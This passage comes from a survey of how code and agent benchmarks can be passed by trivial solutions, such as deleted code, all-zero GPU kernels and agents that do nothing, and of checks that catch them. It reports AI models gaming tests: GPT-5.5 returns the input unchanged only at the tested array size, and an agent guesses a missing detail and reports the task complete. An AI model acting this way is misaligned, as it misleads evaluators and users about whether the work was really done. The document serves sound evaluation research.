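Vera-Pérez and colleagues also traced some of the cases to their causes and proposed fixes to the developers. Several of the causes would be hard to spot by reading the tests:

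- Apache Commons IO has a class that copies whatever a program writes into two output streams. The test wrote some data and asserted that the two streams held the same bytes. With the writing function emptied, both streams stay empty, so they are still equal. The fix was to compare each stream with the data it should contain.
- In Apache Commons Collections, some functions exist only to raise an error saying that the operation is unsupported. The test called them inside a `try` block that caught the error, but an emptied function raises no error and the test ends normally. The fix was a line after the call that makes the test fail if execution gets that far.
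- Apache Commons Codec has a function that decides whether two names have the same phonetic code. The test called it on a list of pairs and ignored the answers. When the researchers added the missing assertion, it turned out that the first pair in the list, Meyer and Müller, was wrong.
- In SAT4J, a program for solving logic problems, 68 tests ran an optimization without using what it gained. The results were the same with or without it.

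The developers accepted all the fixes the researchers wrote, but they did not always act when they received only a description of the problem.

Extreme mutation is also much faster than testing small changes. For Spoon, a library that analyses Java code, Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry report about two and a half hours with Descartes and nearly 57 hours with the standard set of small changes. In the industrial project, the times were 13 and 37 minutes, and a larger set of small changes took four hours. Extreme mutation also leaves fewer surviving mutants to review. In the industrial project, 409 extreme mutants survived the tests, compared with 2,176 small ones.

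### Program repair that deletes code

The studies of pseudo-tested functions measured what would happen if code were removed. Automatic program repair shows what happens when a search can succeed by removing code. A search can also succeed this way when an evaluator samples a model until a program passes the tests.

Qi and colleagues found that deletion also accounted for 37 of the 44 test-passing patches by RSRepair, which searches at random, and 22 of the 27 by AE, a third tool. With GenProg's 104 of 110, that makes 163 of 181 patches, or 90%. Deletion was only one of several changes the tools could make, but it was usually the one that satisfied the tests.

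Qi and colleagues' own tool, Kali, removes functionality in three ways. It deletes a line or block of code, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a `return` statement so that the rest of a function never runs. The last of these comes closest to a stub: inserted at the top of a function, it has the same effect as an empty body or a default return. The table shows how many defects each tool patched well enough to pass the tests, and how many it repaired correctly:

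| Tool | Defects attempted | Patch passes the tests | Patch is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the others on both counts. Qi and colleagues did not recommend it for fixing bugs, though they thought its patches could help a developer locate one. Its more lasting use is as a baseline. If a tool that can only delete code scores as well as a sophisticated one, the score doesn't measure sophistication. A stub can serve as the same kind of baseline for a code benchmark. The comparison with Kali held up well enough that, ten years later, the conference that published the paper invited Qi and colleagues to give its most influential paper talk.

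They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using corrected test scripts and added tests that its wrong patches failed, and it produced no patches. The better tests removed the false successes but didn't help GenProg find correct repairs. Often the original program failed only one test, so no partial score could guide the search from the broken program to one that passed every test.

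Stronger tools than GenProg and its relatives had the same problem. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two of them, SPR and Prophet, on 69 of the same defects. For most of the programs, among the patches the tools had time to try, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and by as much as a thousand to one. For the PHP interpreter the ratio was only in the tens, which Long and Rinard attribute to its test suite, which has about ten times as many tests as any other in the set. When they let the tools consider more kinds of change, the search space contained correct patches for more defects, but the tools often found fewer correct patches, partly because a wrong patch passed the tests first.

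Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran a Java version of Kali and two other tools on 224 bugs. They included the Kali version to detect weak tests, and wrote that it was clearly not a repair technique. The three tools produced 84 patches that passed the tests. The researchers judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide about the other 12.

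*A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) tried the same tool on 1,918 failed builds of open-source projects, each with exactly one failing test. Deleting code made all the tests pass in 52 of them, or 2.7%. That is far lower than the rates for pseudo-tested functions, but a deletion patch has to make a failing test pass without breaking the others, while a stub only has to keep passing tests from failing.

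Some of these deletions passed because the existing tests were faulty, which adding more tests wouldn't fix. In one project, the test expected a speed of 10 where the correct value was 0. The patch removed the line that returns false when two records differ, so all records counted as equal and the test passed. In another, the test checked an object's priority only if the object had one, so the patch avoided the check by deleting the line that sets the priority. Ginelli and colleagues call this second kind a rottening test, meaning a test with an assertion that doesn't run. An evaluator who finds a surviving stub should therefore check the existing tests for mistakes before adding new ones.

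### How to interpret the results

A stub that passes every test shows that the suite accepts a wrong program, unless the stub is correct, as it sometimes is. In Java, the function `hashCode` returns a number that helps the language store an object, and it may return the same number for every object. This is slow but correct, so both Niedermayr and colleagues and Vera-Pérez and colleagues disregarded `hashCode`. Ginelli and colleagues describe a deletion that made a function in the security library pac4j always return null, which had the same effect as the developers' own repair. Comparing the stub with the reference solution on more inputs usually shows whether the stub is wrong.

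Developers may also know that a function is weakly tested and not mind. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested functions with the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more tests. They dismissed the others because, for example, the code was trivial, little used or generated automatically. These are sensible reasons for a team with limited time, but they don't justify weak tests in a benchmark where a model has to write the function and a pass is reported as a solution. If the function isn't worth testing, it would be better to choose a different task.

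Tests that miss a stub can still catch smaller changes to the same function. In 63 of the pseudo-tested functions that Vera-Pérez and colleagues found, the tests caught every small mutant, though about half of these functions had only one or two mutants. The most extreme case was a function in jsoup, a library for reading web pages. The tests caught all 69 of its small mutants because each made the program crash, but they passed when the whole body was removed because nothing crashed.

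Another function, in a project called AuthzForce, raises an error if it receives fewer than two arguments. The tests always supplied more than two, so they fail if a mutant raises the error every time but still pass if the check is removed. An empty body passes tests like these even though they catch many broken versions of the function. An evaluator should therefore run the stubs even when a test suite scores well on ordinary mutation testing.

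A more serious limitation of the method is that tests can reject every stub and still miss smaller faults. Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry show a function whose tests rejected every stub but still passed after a small mutant altered a special value used in a rare case. For SCIFIO, the tests caught 94% of the stubs but only 48% of the small mutants. *Mind the Gap* (2023) compared stub scores with small-mutant scores on well-tested files from popular Java projects and found that they differed greatly. It suggests that stubs are most useful early on, when whole functions may have no effective tests, and may reveal little once the remaining gaps are smaller.

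## Numerical checks that an array of zeros can pass

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and does one part of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives language models 250 kernel-writing tasks: 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short chains of operations (level 2) and 50 whole neural networks (level 3). Each task supplies reference code in PyTorch, a neural-network library, and a function that generates random inputs. The model must write a faster replacement. The evaluator runs both programs on five random inputs of one fixed size, compares their outputs and measures their running times. The main score is the share of tasks where the kernel is correct and its speedup over PyTorch exceeds a chosen factor.

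Returning an array of zeros takes almost no time, so if the comparison accepts the zeros, the kernel counts as correct and its measured speedup is very large.

Ouyang and colleagues chose five inputs after testing 100 generated kernels on both 5 and 100 inputs. Every kernel that compiled, ran without crashing and returned the right shape either passed on all the inputs or failed on all of them. But the inputs for a task all came from the same generator, so a kernel that relies on something they have in common will pass however many are used.

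### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

Two correct kernels rarely give identical results, because computers round at each step and the total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. KernelBench therefore uses PyTorch's `allclose` function, which accepts an output value o for a reference value r if

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|

The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed amount of error, while the relative tolerance, rtol, allows more error for larger values. KernelBench originally allowed an error of 0.01. It now sets both tolerances to 0.01 for 16-bit formats such as bf16 and to 0.0001 for fp32, the ordinary 32-bit format.

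Putting o = 0 into the rule gives the condition for zeros to pass:

|r| ≤ atol / (1 − rtol)

With atol and rtol both set to 0.01, an array of zeros passes if no correct value is larger than about 0.0101 in magnitude. Nearly all of that limit comes from atol. Zeros have a relative error of 100%, so rtol would have to be close to 1 for them to pass because of it.

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number, then divides each result by the sum of the results in that row. KernelBench's softmax task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 columns, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times larger. Because the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the largest correct value is only about 4.0 × 10⁻⁶.

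Even in a much shorter row of 200 columns, the largest value would be about 0.008, so zeros would pass. Some of the benchmark's tasks finished so quickly that the time needed to start a kernel dominated the measurement. To correct this, Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, enlarged the arrays in levels 1 and 2. This made it easier for zeros to pass, because longer softmax rows have smaller values.

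Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, compared the largest correct value with the tolerance on the first 60 level-1 tasks. Zeros pass four of them in bf16 and two in fp32:

| Task | Largest correct value | fp32 (tolerance 0.0001) | bf16 (tolerance 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | zeros pass | zeros pass |
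| Frobenius norm | 0.000040 | zeros pass | zeros pass |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | zeros fail | zeros pass |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | zeros fail | zeros pass |

Two incorrect softmax kernels in their own results had already passed such a check. One, with a recorded speedup of 283×, wrote only 0.3% of its output, and its rows summed to 0.0026 instead of 1. The other, with a speedup of 1.741×, was considered their best result for two days. It applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 columns, so every row summed to 384, the number of blocks. Its values were about 384 times too large, but the correct values were so small that one of 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ became only 0.0015.

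Agarwal and colleagues investigated the faster kernel only because its speed was physically impossible. Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends checking for this routinely by calculating the shortest time the hardware allows. A bf16 softmax on these arrays has to read 1.6 billion two-byte values and write as many, which comes to about 6.4 GB. Agarwal and colleagues took roughly 1.5 TB per second as achievable on their GPUs, so moving that much data would take at least 4 milliseconds. A real 283× speedup would therefore mean that PyTorch took at least 1.2 seconds. The block-by-block kernel would pass this check because it did read and write every value.

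To reject zeros, atol would have to be very small. Zeros pass the softmax task at 0.0001, and would also pass PyTorch's `assert_close`, whose default atol is 0.00001. Correct kernels also start to fail as atol shrinks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, a stricter version of the benchmark, use a tolerance of 0.001 for fp32. When they tried 0.0001, the share of level-1 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, which they attribute to legitimate rounding differences in long sums.

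No single tolerance suits every operation. *MKEvolve* (2026) measured the largest errors of correct fp32 kernels at about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for softmax and 10⁻³ for a convolution. Evaluators typically set tolerances ten to a thousand times looser than a kernel's measured error, according to Sarkar's *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026). Production code also uses loose tolerances. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) cites a test in the kernel library Liger with an atol of 10,000.

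A kernel can also pass without writing anything. If it reserves memory for its output but never fills it, that memory may still hold the answer the reference implementation just computed. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, describes removing a suspiciously fast result that probably arose this way. Running the kernel before the reference avoids the problem.

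### Tasks whose correct output never changes

For some tasks an array of zeros is the right answer. Zhang and colleagues removed three level-2 tasks for this reason, numbers 23, 80 and 83. Problem 80 has four steps:

1. Multiply the input by a matrix of weights, which gives a row of numbers for each example.
2. Keep only the largest number in each row.
3. Subtract the mean of the row.
4. Apply GELU, a function that turns 0 into 0.

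After step 2, each row contains a single number. The mean of a single number is the number itself, so step 3 always gives zero, and step 4 doesn't change that. For example, step 2 reduces a row of 3, 7 and 5 to 7, and step 3 gives 7 − 7 = 0. Problem 83 replaces every positive value with 0 and then every negative value with 0. Problem 23 averages values right after a normalization step has subtracted the mean from them.

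GPT-5.5 returned zeros for all three tasks and recorded speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Without these tasks, its geometric mean speedup on level 2 was 0.85×, slower than PyTorch. Including them would have raised it to about 0.98×.

To look for other such tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran every reference program with three random seeds on four versions of its inputs: unchanged, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They flagged a task only if the output stayed the same across the seeds in all four versions. Using only unchanged inputs would have flagged more tasks, mostly deep untrained networks whose outputs were lost in rounding error. Using all four versions flagged only the three known tasks out of 250.

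Returning zeros for problem 80 is arguably not an error. The kernel computes the function that the task specifies, and an engineer who found this chain of operations in real code would gladly replace it with a constant. The fault lies in the task, because passing it doesn't show whether the model can write a kernel. Passing also doesn't distinguish a model that noticed the chain always gives zero from one that gave up and returned zeros.

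Zeros are not always the correct output for these problems. The normalization in problem 23 also multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. PyTorch initializes the scale to 1 and the offset to 0, so the average is zero in a new network but generally not in a trained one. Even in problem 80, zero is wrong if the input contains NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0), because NaN minus NaN is NaN.

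It is also hard to say how much simplification makes a task worthless. Zhang and colleagues kept problems 18, 42 and 44, where simplifying the algebra gave speedups above 10×, because their outputs still depend on the input. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, excluded far more tasks, which lowered their average speedup on levels 1 and 2 from 3.13× to 1.49×. They flagged most of the excluded level-2 tasks only because the reference code was inefficient, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of trivial kernels.

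One of their examples does come close to a trivial kernel. The task takes a mean over all channels, which leaves one value at each position, and the softmax of a single value is always 1. A generated kernel used 1.0 directly and ran 123 times as fast as PyTorch. It still contains the loops for the preceding convolution but never uses their result, so a compiler can delete them. Scaling Intelligence Lab later repaired tasks of this kind by changing the order of the operations, and replaced only those it could not repair.

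Other outputs barely change from one random input to the next. Averages over large arrays are a typical case. KernelBench's hinge loss task averages more than a billion terms built from random predictions between 0 and 1 and random targets of −1 or 1, and the result is almost always within 0.01 of 1. With atol and rtol both at 0.01, the allowance around 1 is about 0.02, so a kernel that returned 1.0 without reading its input would pass. An evaluator who tried only zeros would miss this. METR removed 45 tasks from levels 1 to 3 with filters for outputs within 0.01 of zero, outputs that barely changed with the random seed and outputs that were too uniform.

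### Inputs that are all positive

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. KernelBench's ReLU task draws its inputs from between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. The kernel's measured speedup was 374×, the highest Zhang and colleagues saw.

The kernel did this only for arrays of 4,096 by 393,216, the size used in the test, and ran a proper ReLU for any other size. Zhang and colleagues consider this deliberate, and it is close to hard-coding, since the model's prompt included the input generator. But a kernel that always returned its input, for whatever reason, would pass the same test.

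Multiplying the inputs by −1 shows that the kernel is wrong, because the correct output is then all zeros, while the kernel returns negative numbers. A tighter tolerance can't catch the error, because the kernel's output on the original inputs is exactly right. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu et al., 2026) points out that new random seeds can't catch it either, since every number the generator produces is positive.

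Scaling Intelligence Lab added an optional function, `rand_mix`, that draws inputs from several distributions. Two of them, the exponential and the lognormal, produce only positive numbers, so an evaluator who uses only one of these two reintroduces the same fault.

Inputs drawn from a narrow range can also make most of an output zero. One task computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1, and after about 150 columns the product is too small for fp32 to represent. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that fills the output with zeros in advance and stops each row when the product reaches zero, which makes the kernel 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hack that survived their tests. It is a mild one, because zero times any finite number is zero, so the kernel gives a wrong result only if a NaN or an infinity comes later in the row.

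A worse kernel could pass the same task by computing only the first few dozen columns and leaving the rest at zero, because practically every product after those columns is below Zhang and colleagues' tolerance of 0.001. A test that multiplies the inputs by 3 would catch this kernel, since the products then tend to grow. But the reference overflows on those inputs, and Zhang and colleagues had dropped that test for this task.

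### What each remedy catches

Agarwal and colleagues propose three checks to replace `allclose`: the relative error of the whole output, the share of the output that the kernel wrote, and properties that any correct output must have, such as softmax rows that sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues rescale and negate the inputs. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, put NaNs and infinities in the input and require the output to have them in the same places as the reference, with the same signs. The table applies these checks to one trivial kernel for each fault.

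| Check | Zeros for softmax | Zeros for problem 80 | Input returned for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error of the whole output | catches | undefined (0/0) | misses |
| Share of output written | catches | misses | misses |
| Rows sum to 1 | catches | does not apply | does not apply |
| Inputs × 3, × 0.01 and × −1 | misses | misses | catches |
| NaNs and infinities in the input | catches | catches | catches |

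Relative error is the square root of the sum of squared errors, divided by the square root of the sum of squared correct values. An array of zeros has a relative error of 1, however small the correct values are. Agarwal and colleagues require a relative error below 0.02, so zeros fail. That limit alone would let a kernel skip about one value in 2,500, so they also require the largest single error to be less than 5% of the largest correct value. A missing softmax value would cause an error above 5%.

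Applying relative error to each value separately is riskier because, as Shi explains, a correct kernel can have a huge relative error when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Agarwal and colleagues divided by values close to zero, which made three correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. Shi instead calculates a separate error limit for each value from the input and the rounding steps. This method caught 116 of 124 deliberately broken kernels, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and rejected none of the correct kernels in the main tests.

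Cosine similarity is not enough on its own, because it measures only the direction of the output and ignores overall scale. The block-by-block softmax kernel would do well on it, since its output is close to the correct one multiplied by 384. For tasks with very low-precision numbers, *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity but also limits the size of the error.

Measuring the share of output written detects the 283× kernel. Agarwal and colleagues say any one of their three checks detects both bad softmax kernels, but the block-by-block kernel fills its whole output, so this check should miss it. It would also miss a kernel that filled the array with some other constant. If that constant is 1/393,216, each row adds up to 1, so the array also passes the row-sum check. It still fails the first check because its relative error is about 0.28.

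Rescaling the inputs does not stop zeros from passing the softmax test, because each row of the output adds up to 1 whatever the inputs are. The largest correct value stays below 0.00001 on all four versions, so zeros pass them all at Zhang and colleagues' tolerance of 0.001. Inputs can also be scaled too far. Du and colleagues found that multiplying inputs of mixed sign by 300 could make a correct kernel fail. A test generator they rebuilt from a published description rejected correct kernels 107 times.

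Du and colleagues also used mutation testing to measure how much each change in the stricter benchmark improves fault detection. The official check missed 16.9% of the inserted faults that some valid input could expose. The four versions of the inputs raised the detection rate by 4.0 percentage points, and the tighter tolerance raised it by a further 4.5. These faults are mostly subtler than returning zeros, so the figures don't show how many trivial kernels either change would catch.

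The test with NaNs and infinities catches all three kernels in the table and needs no tolerance. A softmax row that contains a NaN should be NaN throughout, and ReLU should turn negative infinity into 0. This test is the most debatable check, since a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. Shah and Shrestha ran their checks on 2,638 generated kernels that another system had accepted, and 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no tolerance. When the test with NaNs and infinities is excluded, the figure is 8.7%. Many of the failures are kernels that perform the computation but mishandle NaN.

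None of these checks makes problem 80 informative. Even the NaN test would only lead a model to handle NaN as a special case and return zeros otherwise. Such a task needs a different chain of operations, and the constant-output detector can find it before any model attempts it.

Outputs below the tolerance are just as easy to find in advance, by running a kernel that returns zeros or by comparing the largest correct value with atol. Agarwal and colleagues needed this check when they wrote 12 new tasks for recommendation systems. In their first draft, the largest correct value in one task was 0.0125, barely above the bf16 tolerance of 0.01. After they changed the starting weights, the largest correct value in every task was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

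## Do-nothing runs in benchmarks for AI agents

An array of zeros passes a kernel test when the correct values are close to zero. In agent tasks such as booking a flight, editing a file or changing a setting, the grader inspects the final state of the database or the files. If the correct final state is the same as the starting state, an agent that does nothing likewise passes.

An evaluator can find these tasks with a do-nothing run, which the grader scores like any other.

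### A refund that the agent must refuse

τ-bench measures how well agents handle customer service. The agent gets a company's policy, talks to a customer played by a language model, and can look up and change records in a database. Some tasks concern an airline and others a shop. The grader compares the final database with the expected one, and for some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

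In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task doesn't require any particular text in the reply. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can therefore pass by doing nothing, without opening the booking or answering the customer.

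The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did worse on the airline tasks, scoring 35%. Current models are much stronger, but the do-nothing agent's score doesn't depend on the model being tested.

Requiring every attempt to succeed makes the do-nothing agent look even better compared with agents whose results vary. Besides pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts, τ-bench uses pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, to measure reliability. The do-nothing agent does the same thing on every attempt, so it scores 38% on both measures for any k. An agent that succeeds on every task with probability 0.8, independently each time, has a pass^1 of 80% but a pass^5 of 33%.

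### Two counts for the retail tasks

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found fewer such tasks. They gave τ-bench's released scoring function an empty record of actions, a test that requires no model and takes seconds. Five of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%) passed. Those five required neither a change to the database nor any particular text, the same two conditions that Zhu and colleagues describe.

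If both studies used 115 tasks, 6.0% is about seven, so their counts differ by two. Neither paper explains why. The task set may have changed between the studies, or an agent that returns immediately may not be quite the same as an empty record of actions. The difference is small compared with the gap between retail and airline, which exists because the agent has to turn down far more of the airline requests.

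τ-bench's grader is not lax in general. When Zhang and colleagues took a passing run and corrupted one of its database changes, the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer in the required text had the same effect. The fault lies in the tasks where the right outcome is no change.

An overall verdict on a benchmark can hide these tasks. Zhang and colleagues mark each benchmark they audit as pass or fail on a list of items, and τ-bench passes the item on empty submissions because its grader gives no credit for format alone. The five retail tasks appear only in the paper's supplement. Evaluators should therefore check the results of a do-nothing run task by task.

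### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues include the τ-bench case in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is for people who build or use agent benchmarks. The checklist has three parts. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means a positive result from the grader indicates success. The third part covers what the developers report.

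Several items bear on do-nothing runs:

- The expected final state should be complex enough that trivial changes are unlikely to produce it.
- A required answer should be hard to guess.
- The grader should check parts of the state that the agent had no reason to touch, as well as the parts it was supposed to change.
- The developers should report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

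Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, and nine failed the last item. GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, passed because its developers had reported the score of a plain search engine.

The checklist's marks are not fully consistent. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, loses a point under one item because a do-nothing agent can pass 4.4% of its tasks. τ-bench gets the point for the same item, even though a do-nothing agent passes 38% of its airline tasks. The do-nothing score is more informative than a mark on the checklist, and anyone with access to the grader can measure it.

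### Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it

SWE-bench gives an agent a code repository and a bug report from GitHub, and the agent has to write a patch. Each task comes from a fix that the project's developers made. At least one of the task's tests must fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Other tests pass both before and after the fix, and are used to catch damage to the rest of the program. An agent solves the task only if both kinds pass.

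A do-nothing run leaves the old code unchanged, so at least one test still fails. The run therefore scores zero if the benchmark requires every test to pass. Partial credit would need a correction, because on a task with 2 tests that fail before the fix and 98 that pass, a do-nothing run passes 98% of the tests.

The rule ensures that an agent has to change something. It doesn't ensure that the change is a repair, because a patch can also make a failing test pass by removing the behaviour that the test complains about:

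```python
def check_age(age):
    if age > 65:
        raise ValueError("age out of range")

def test_older_customer():
    check_age(70)
```

Suppose the limit should have been 120, and a user reports that older customers can't register. The test fails on this code and passes once someone changes 65 to 120. It also passes if someone replaces the whole body with `pass`, which turns the function into a trivial program that accepts any age. Repair tools succeeded in the same way when they deleted code.

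A test checking that an age of 130 raises an error would catch the deletion. But that test also passes on the old code, since 130 is above 65, so it does not meet the fail-before rule. It would have to be among the tests that pass both before and after the change. Those are usually the project's existing tests, which may never have checked an upper limit.

Partly correct patches can also pass the tests. Zhu and colleagues describe a bug in the plotting library seaborn, which could not fit a curve to data with missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately. It passed because the rows that lacked x in the test data also lacked y. If one row lacks x and a different row lacks y, the patch leaves two columns of the same length but pairs the wrong values.

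Zhu and colleagues also cite an earlier audit, UTBoost, which found that agents had passed without resolving the issue on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of the benchmark. The figure was about 8% for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset. These figures cover every kind of wrong patch, so they don't show how many agents removed the behaviour under test.

### Empty-solution controls in Terminal-Bench

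Terminal-Bench tests agents that work at a command line. Its contributors write the tasks from scratch, so most have no earlier broken version from which to derive a failing test. A control run serves the same purpose. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, analysed the production record of the benchmark's third version, which covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs:

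| Kind of run | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 21,219 | measure whether agents solve the task |
| Agent told to pass by any route | 4,668 | find ways around the tests |
| Reference solution | 1,605 | check that the tests accept a correct solution |
| Empty solution | 1,309 | check that the tests reject doing nothing |

The developers call the last kind a nop run, short for "no operation". There were about two nop runs for every scored task, so the control was a routine part of production.

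As with stubs, the meaning of a nop run depends on whether the reference solution passes:

| Reference solution | Nop run | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | the tests accept one real solution and reject an untouched environment |
| passes | passes | the tests can't distinguish the solution from no work |
| fails | fails | the task may be broken, so the failed nop run is no evidence of good tests |
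| fails | passes | the tests reward the starting state, and the reference solution disturbs it |

The third row is a real possibility. Of the 125 tasks that no ordinary agent passed, 14 had a reference solution that failed.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues point out that even the first row rules out only the simplest leak. Four of the 125 tasks could be passed only by getting around the tests, and a nop run does nothing to get around them. Also, if the tests check only that an output file exists, a nop run fails but an agent that creates an empty file passes, so both are worth trying.

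### Full marks for an empty file

In one task from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks, the agent has to summarise a book chapter. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen et al., 2026) examines a run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the grader gave it a perfect score.

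The cause differs from the one in τ-bench, where leaving the database unchanged was the right outcome for the refund. An empty summary is never right, and the grader had the information needed to reject it but did not use it. Shao and colleagues recommend that graders award points only to submissions that pass the validity check. When they rescored the run with that check applied, it lost the entire point it had been awarded. This was a single task, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of WildClawBench's scores.

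Shao and colleagues record separately how much an agent exploited a flaw and whether the score was misleading. They found that the agent exploited nothing in this run, but the score was completely misleading. A search for suspicious behaviour would have missed the problem because the agent had given up.

Graders that award points for form can give a lot of credit to an empty file. In Zhang and colleagues' ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable simulated service. The original grader checked the format of the submission and what the agent said about it, but never compared the records with the true ones. An empty data file with tidy metadata and a good log scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

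Real models benefited from this too. When Zhang and colleagues had the models handle every step themselves, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.523 on one task without submitting a single correct record. Comparing the submissions with the true records reduced its score to zero.

### What to do when a do-nothing run passes

The simplest remedy is to drop any task that a do-nothing agent passes. This makes sense when the pass comes from a mistake that isn't worth repairing, or when the benchmark is meant to measure only whether agents can carry out actions. It would be drastic for τ-bench's airline tasks, since it would remove 38% of them.

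Another option is to require evidence that the agent did the work. For the refund, the grader could require that the agent opened the booking, or that its reply told the customer why a refund was impossible. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *MultiVerse*, a benchmark from November 2026 in which agents handle requests across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. It has up to four checks per task:

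- Code checks specific facts about the final state, such as whether the agent sent one reply to a certain email.
- A language model compares the agent's changes to the database with those of the reference solution, and looks for unwanted changes elsewhere.
- A language model compares the agent's final message with a reference answer. This covers requests for information, which leave the database unchanged.
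- A language model checks whether the agent followed any special instructions, and can read the record of its actions to do so.

An attempt at a MultiVerse task has to pass every check that applies to that task. Every reference solution uses at least three different tools, and the median solution makes 17 tool calls, so doing nothing would be nearly right for few tasks, if any.

Agents can also pass by accident on tasks that require action. One group of MultiVerse tasks omits a detail that the agent has to ask for, such as the user's preferred dinner time. In 248 of 18,000 attempts at these tasks, agents passed without asking, usually because a default choice matched the expected answer or something in the user's files suggested it.

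Evidence checks also introduce errors. Human auditors agreed with 97.5% of the verdicts that MultiVerse's language-model judges gave on database changes, but only 92% of those on final messages. WebArena also uses a language model to judge some replies, and it accepted empty replies for tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

A simple text match can accept a reply that contains far too much. Some τ-bench tasks require the reply to contain only a short piece of text, such as "4". Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that changes nothing and outputs the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, a little more than the do-nothing agent. Requiring the agent to look up a record has limits too, since it could open every booking and then refuse every request. It is better to require a fact that the agent could only have learned from the right record, and to limit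 how much else the reply may contain.

The evaluator can also keep the task and report the do-nothing agent's score as a floor next to the scores of real agents. This takes almost no work, and readers of the GPT-4o result would have seen at once that 35% was below the floor. Better still, the evaluator can report separate scores for the tasks that a do-nothing run passes and the tasks that it fails. An agent that scores 35% on the airline tasks could have passed anywhere from 0% to 56% of the tasks that require action, depending on how many of its points came from tasks that require none.

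### Tasks where restraint is correct

Refusing a refund is part of the job that τ-bench is meant to measure, and there is a good case for keeping such tasks. If a benchmark drops every task that a do-nothing run passes, it stops measuring whether agents know when to leave things alone:

| Agent | Refundable ticket | Non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | fail | pass |
| Refunds every ticket | pass | fail |
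| Checks the ticket and follows the policy | pass | pass |

Without the right-hand column, an agent that refunds every ticket gets full marks. This agent is as trivial as one that stops immediately, and it would do more damage in a real company. Similarly, discarding every test that expects False from the tests for a yes/no function would let a program that always returns True pass.

Evaluators can keep the refusal tasks without rewarding inaction by writing tasks in pairs, with the same request but different bookings, and giving credit only when the agent handles both correctly. Neither trivial agent in the table would then score anything. Where pairs are impractical, evaluators can require a small action as part of the refusal, such as recording the request in the customer's file, so that the correct final state differs from the starting state.

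Current agents still need to be tested on whether they ask for missing information. In MultiVerse's tasks with a missing detail, 29.5% of attempts ended without any reply from the user, usually with a wrong result. Yang and colleagues read 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026. In 22 of them, the model asked for the missing information. In some of the others, it guessed and reported that the task was complete.

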